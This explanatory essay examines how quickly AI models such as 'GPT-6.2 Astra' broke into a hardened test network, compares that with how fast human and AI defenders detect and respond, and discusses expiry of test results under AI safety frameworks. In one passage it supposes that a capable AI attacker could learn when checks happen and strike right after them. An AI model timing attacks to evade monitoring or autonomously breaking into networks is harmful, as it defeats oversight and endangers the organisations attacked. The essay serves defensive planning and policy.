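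People had believed assumptions like this one partly because attempts to disprove them had failed, and they trust ciphers for a similar reason. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, reprints a two-year-old note on why several problems seem hard. One reason it gives is that many people had worked on them without success, which is worth noting but isn't mathematical evidence. Fortnow discussed a stronger version of ETH on the same blog in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016). He thought researchers couldn't be completely confident in such assumptions but were unlikely to disprove them soon. The stronger version implies ETH, so it is false too.

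None of this makes any cipher in use quicker to break. ETH concerns what happens as n grows without limit, whereas AES-128 has a key of fixed length. The estimate of 128 bits also comes from known attacks on AES, not from ETH. An attacker could write the search for an AES key as a logical formula, but the formula would need extra variables for the cipher's intermediate steps. If it had 10,000 variables (an invented but modest number), the new method would have to divide the exponent by 78 just to be as fast as trying every key.

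It comes nowhere near that. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), Szeider calculated from the paper's own settings that the version with the best bound tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version will ever beat the programs people already use to solve these problems.

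The refutation doesn't cover every hard problem either. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, for example, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Results that assumed ETH have lost their support but may still be true. It is still unknown whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly also has a quick method for finding them. Even a proof that P = NP might not affect ciphers, because the method could be too slow to use, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

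Nor does an attack that beats exponential time necessarily ruin a cipher. For RSA, a widely used system that depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number N, the 2012 version of *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* quotes a standard estimate of the attack time,

C e^(1.923 (log N)^(1/3) (log log N)^(2/3)),

where C is a constant. This grows more slowly than an exponential in the length of N, and users of RSA have long dealt with it by choosing longer keys. That works against a known method. An owner can't work out how much longer the key must be to resist a method nobody has found yet.

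It is harder to say how much the failure of ETH should reduce confidence in other assumptions. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* argues that AI has a real chance of showing that every relevant cipher is breakable, though it accepts that this is much harder than breaking one. The refutation of ETH is weak evidence for that claim, because an impractical method for 3-SAT is a long way from a practical attack on AES. It is better evidence that decades of failure by human experts don't rule out success by an AI model. New methods can also improve quickly. One month after the original proofs, Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler one. A simpler proof isn't a faster attack, but a defender who needs a secret to stay safe for thirty years should allow for better methods as well as faster computers.

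## Is the measured delay long enough for defenders to respond?

The measured delay is probably too short for a typical organisation to respond. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to break into Zero Energy, while the median intruder in a large set of real cases from 2025 went unnoticed for two weeks. A team that could notice and stop an attack within five hours would have had time to stop every test run.

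### How long defenders take

The two-week figure comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports that the median dwell time, the time from intrusion to detection, was 14 days across Mandiant's investigations worldwide, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers. In 52% of cases the organisation detected the intrusion itself, up from 43% in 2024.

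These figures cover only intrusions that Mandiant was called in to investigate, so they rarely include one that staff stopped in twenty minutes and never include one that nobody noticed. Dwell time also depends on what the intruder wants, because an extortionist ends it by demanding money, while a spy tries to prolong it. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise to 14 days largely to intruders who hide for longer, often in network devices that produce little monitoring data. Defenders may therefore be no slower than before at spotting other intruders.

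Figures for reaction time are older and scarcer. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, searched a public database of breaches for the three times in Schwartau's inequality. The database held 1,795 hacking or malware incidents up to 2016. Only 150 had an exact detection time, which averaged 198 days, and 58 had a usable containment time, which averaged about ten days. Under the database's rules, containment time runs from the start of the intrusion, so it should not be shorter than detection time, but in many entries it is. Farhang and Grossklags think many organisations reported only the time they spent recovering, which is closer to the reaction time, R.

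Only five incidents had an exact time for the theft of data, and those times ranged from two days to two months. Four of the five also had an exact detection time, and in all four the human intruders finished stealing the data before they were detected. These incidents happened long before AI models could attack a network.

### A slow, a typical and a fast defender

The table compares three defenders with the times measured on Zero Energy. The slow defender takes 122 days to detect an attack and ten days to stop it. The typical defender takes 14 days to detect it and an assumed one day to stop it. The fast defender takes an hour to detect it and another hour to stop it. AISI contained its own incident in July within about an hour of discovering it, so stopping an attack that quickly is possible, but the hour for detection is invented.

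| Defender | D + R | GPT-6 Astra (42.6 hours) | GPT-6.2 Astra (15.4 hours) | Twelve copies of GPT-6.2 Astra (5.3 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 132 days | 130 days late | 131 days late | 132 days late |
| Typical | 15 days | 13 days late | 14 days late | 15 days late |
| Fast | 2 hours | 41 hours to spare | 13 hours to spare | 3 hours to spare |

The slow and typical defenders would be too late even if they reacted instantly. The fast defender has time to spare in every column, but the evidence for that is weak. None of the twelve test runs took less than 5.3 hours, but with so few runs, the true share that would could still be as high as about 22% (at 95% confidence).

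A team that can respond quickly also has to be at work when the attack happens. Schwartau counts 64 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning, which is longer than either model's median time. A typical GPT-6 Astra run that began at 5 p.m. on Friday would end before noon on Sunday. In an example from Farhang and Grossklags, a co-pilot who hijacked an Ethiopian airliner in 2014 was detected very quickly because he told ground control what he was doing. He still landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. without an escort, because the Swiss Air Force didn't start work until eight.

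### Why the comparison is rough

Dwell time includes weeks in which a spy may do almost nothing, so it doesn't measure how long defenders need to notice a busy attacker. The Astra models spent hours experimenting on the network's defences, and a security team might have noticed that within the first hour. Zero Energy can't show whether one would have, because nobody was watching the network.

An attacker who has to stay hidden may also be slower, but GPT-6.2 Astra would have to take about 22 times as long to give a defender who takes 14 days to detect an attack a chance. Many of Mandiant's clients probably also had weaker networks than Zero Energy, so P would have been shorter for them.

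Some delays that defenders relied on have already nearly disappeared. Criminals who specialise in getting into networks often pass their access to a second group, which then does the damage. Kutscher reports that the median time before this hand-off was more than eight hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025. The time fell because the intruders had started installing the second group's tools during the first break-in, not because they had become vastly more skilled. A defender who measured eight hours in 2022 and planned to deal with routine alerts by the end of the day would now be too late.

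### Tests with an AI defender

A few tests include a defender. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 attack the same networks with and without AI defenders. The defenders were either Opus 4.6 or a smaller model, alias2-mini. Most of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security tools and cyber ranges, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

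On two of the networks the attacker had an hour to collect flags, pieces of text that prove it reached a machine.

| Defence | 6 machines: flags taken | First flag | 30 machines: flags taken | First flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 29 minutes | 20 of 30 | 22 minutes |
| One defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 38 to 53 minutes | 18 to 21 of 30 | 23 to 51 minutes |
| One defender on every machine | 0 | none | 0 | none |
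| One defender controlling all machines | 0 | none | 0 | none |

Guarding a single machine achieved little, because the attacker went through a similar one next to it. With a defender on one of the databases, the attacker took 20 of 30 flags, as many as with no defender. The paper's measure still counts this as the defender saving 33% of the flags, which makes the defence look better than it was.

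The complete defences worked because the defenders were faster than the attacker. They started work at once, so D was practically zero, and they needed between 3 and 15 minutes to secure the machines. Without defenders, the attacker took at least 22 minutes to reach its first flag. A model three times as fast would have reached one after seven to ten minutes, before the slowest defenders had finished. The runs in which the attacker captured no flags are also censored, since nobody knows what it would have done in a second hour.

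The defenders won largely by blocking network traffic. On the larger network this made every server unreachable, and one defender locked itself out of the machine it was guarding. A real company can't cut off all its servers every time it suspects an intruder, so the complete defences would be much less useful in practice than the zeros suggest.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also ran tests on two networks that were more realistic, where the defender had a 30-minute head start, a map and the administrators' passwords. In a military scenario, the attacker took all 16 machines when there was no defender and none when there was one. In a company network of about twenty machines, Opus 4.6 as defender slowed the attack by a factor of three and reduced the number of machines taken by 45%. Some of this effect comes from a longer P rather than a faster response, because the defender could repair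 weaknesses before the attack began.

Detecting an attacker quickly helps little if the response then fails. In the company network, alias2-mini noticed the attacker ten times as fast as Opus 4.6 did, but it then failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

If an active defender slowed GPT-6.2 Astra by the same factor of three, its median time on Zero Energy would rise to about 46 hours, still far less than 14 days. However, that factor comes from one attacker on one network.

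Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges with AI defenders will stay difficult as models improve, because both sides can use the better model. They cite an earlier study, by some of the same researchers, that found no significant difference between AI attackers and defenders in hacking contests. But Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

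Safeguards against misuse are one obstacle for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models often refuse defenders' requests. In response, OpenAI offers approved users a version called GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), it completes 95% of a set of advanced security requests, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol. A defender without approval could easily face an attacker using a stolen model that doesn't refuse any requests.

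### When does it pay to keep checking?

Farhang and Grossklags turned Schwartau's three times into a game between an attacker and a defender for control of one system. The attacker starts an attack every *a* days, and each attack takes *P* days to succeed. The defender checks the system every *k* days. If a check finds a completed break-in, the defender resets the system, and the reset takes effect *D* + *R* days later. Each player tries to maximize the share of time it controls the system, minus the cost of its attacks or of its checks and resets.

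Unlike Schwartau's condition, the game assumes that a check never reveals an attack in progress, so even a very long P doesn't give the defender time to interrupt it. Farhang and Grossklags call this assumption pessimistic. It fits a spy who leaves no trace until the break-in is complete better than it fits a safe with an alarm.

If the defender checks often enough (k is at most a − P − D − R), every successful attack lasts until the next check, which is k/2 days away on average, and then until the reset. The attacker's share of the time is

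(k/2 + D + R) / a.

P no longer appears in the formula. Suppose the defender checks every two days and D + R is one day. If an attack comes every 30 days, the attacker controls the system 7% of the time, whether a break-in takes 15 hours or five minutes. If an attack comes every ten days, the share is 20%. In this model, AI does most of its damage by making attacks cheap enough to repeat, and a median cost of $168 suggests that repeating them would be easy.

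If the defender checks rarely (k is at least a + P + D + R), the defender's share is

(a/2 + P) / k.

D and R no longer affect the result, because the attacker is in control most of the time. With an attack every ten days, a check every 60 days and a P of 15.4 hours, the defender controls the system about 9% of the time. Raising P to three days would increase that to 13%. Defenders should therefore spend money on stronger barriers if they check rarely, and on faster detection and reaction if they check often.

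Farhang and Grossklags also calculate how often to check. When attacks are infrequent, the best interval is

k = √(2ca),

where c is the cost of one check, measured in days of control. If a check costs as much as losing the system for 0.05 days and attacks come every 30 days, the defender should check about every 1.7 days.

Checking isn't always worthwhile. In the paper's numerical example, P is 3, D is 10, R is 1, a check costs 5 and a reset costs 10. This gives an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player would want to change alone, with an attack every 14.9 days and a check every 28.9 days. The defender then controls the system 36% of the time but spends the equivalent of 52% of the time on checks and resets. Never checking would give a better payoff, zero, so this isn't an equilibrium if the defender can give up. When checks are rare, defending is worthwhile only if a/2 +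 P, where a is the number of days between attacks, is greater than the combined cost of a check and a reset. In this example, a/2 + P is 10.45 and the combined cost is 15.

The model's attacker is quite simple. It attacks at regular intervals, always needs the same P, never learns from a failed attack, and doesn't know when the next check is due. A capable AI model might work out when checks happen and attack straight after one, which would give it the longest possible time in control. Checking at random times would help against that. The assumption that P stays constant is harder to defend, since the delay on Zero Energy fell by almost two thirds between two AI models released about ten weeks apart.

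### Safety margins and retesting in current rules

The simplest way to allow for a stronger attacker is to add a safety margin. A defender could divide the measured delay by four and require D + R to be shorter than the result. For a measured delay of 15.4 hours, the limit would be just under four hours. If the delay halves every h weeks, a fourfold margin lasts 2h weeks. The two medians from Zero Energy suggest a halving time of about seven weeks, though anything from four to 16 is plausible. The margin would therefore last between two and seven months, although a new route into the network could use it up in a day.

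AI developers' rules mostly concern what a model can do rather than how long a barrier holds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model can reach this threshold in either of two ways. The first is to find unknown weaknesses in many hardened, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them without human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Neither criterion includes a time limit, so a model could qualify whether it needs three minutes or three weeks.

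The framework leaves a margin for uncertainty. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the threshold. Without waiting for confirmation, it paused internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI also delayed the release, according to Axios. It later confirmed the rating, according to OODAloop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities*. Constantin reports that AISI considers the Zero Energy results consistent with that rating for both Astra models.

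OpenAI also retests models that it has changed. It had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level below Critical when it built GPT-5.6-Cyber on that model. It evaluated GPT-5.6-Cyber before launch and gave it the same rating. The new version did better on some tests and worse on others. OpenAI attributes the lower score on one test, which involved finding and reporting weaknesses, to shorter and less detailed reports.

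Developers who sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to include a safety margin that allows for improvements in a model after its assessment, tests that didn't bring out its full ability, and safeguards that fail. The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. Signatories also agree to update their report on a model if something seriously undermines the report's conclusions, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions.

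Six months is a long time by recent standards, since GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra were released only about four months apart. The code applies to developers and their models, so it sets no deadline for a network's owner, even though the owner's measurement goes out of date whenever any company releases a better model.

The NCSC has come closer to setting one. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), it warns that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, the NCSC thinks risk analyses from 2025 or earlier are likely out of date.

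### Should a result expire with each new model?

One argument for giving test evidence an expiry date is that a single model release can change the results a lot. The average success rate on Irregular's tests of complete attacks rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. An owner of a network like Zero Energy who kept relying on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would have trusted a barrier that GPT-6 Astra got through every time. An expiry date also makes somebody responsible for noticing that the evidence is old.

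Those who think retesting is enough can answer that an expired result leaves the owner with no measurement of the delay. With several companies releasing models, results might expire every few weeks, even though not every new model is a better attacker. A new test provides a measurement and needn't cost much to run. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000 at the median price, and AISI finished them in four days. Building the network took five months, but an owner who already has a realistic copy can reuse it.

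Even an owner who can afford to retest whenever a stronger model appears has to rely on an outdated measurement until the new results are ready. If a stronger model appears every ten weeks and the owner needs two weeks to get access, run the test and study the results, the latest measurement is out of date a fifth of the time. That period is longer if attackers get a model before the owner does, for example by stealing one that its developer hasn't released.

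Expiry makes most sense for the results of failed attacks. A failed attack doesn't show the minimum time a more capable attacker would need, so the owner should stop relying on the result as soon as a stronger model exists, without waiting for a new test. The 15.4 hours are an upper limit on the delay, so they still hold when stronger models appear, unless the owner changes the network or attackers lose access to models as good as the one tested. Until the next test, a cautious owner can assume a delay of zero, as Schwartau did, and work on noticing attacks sooner.
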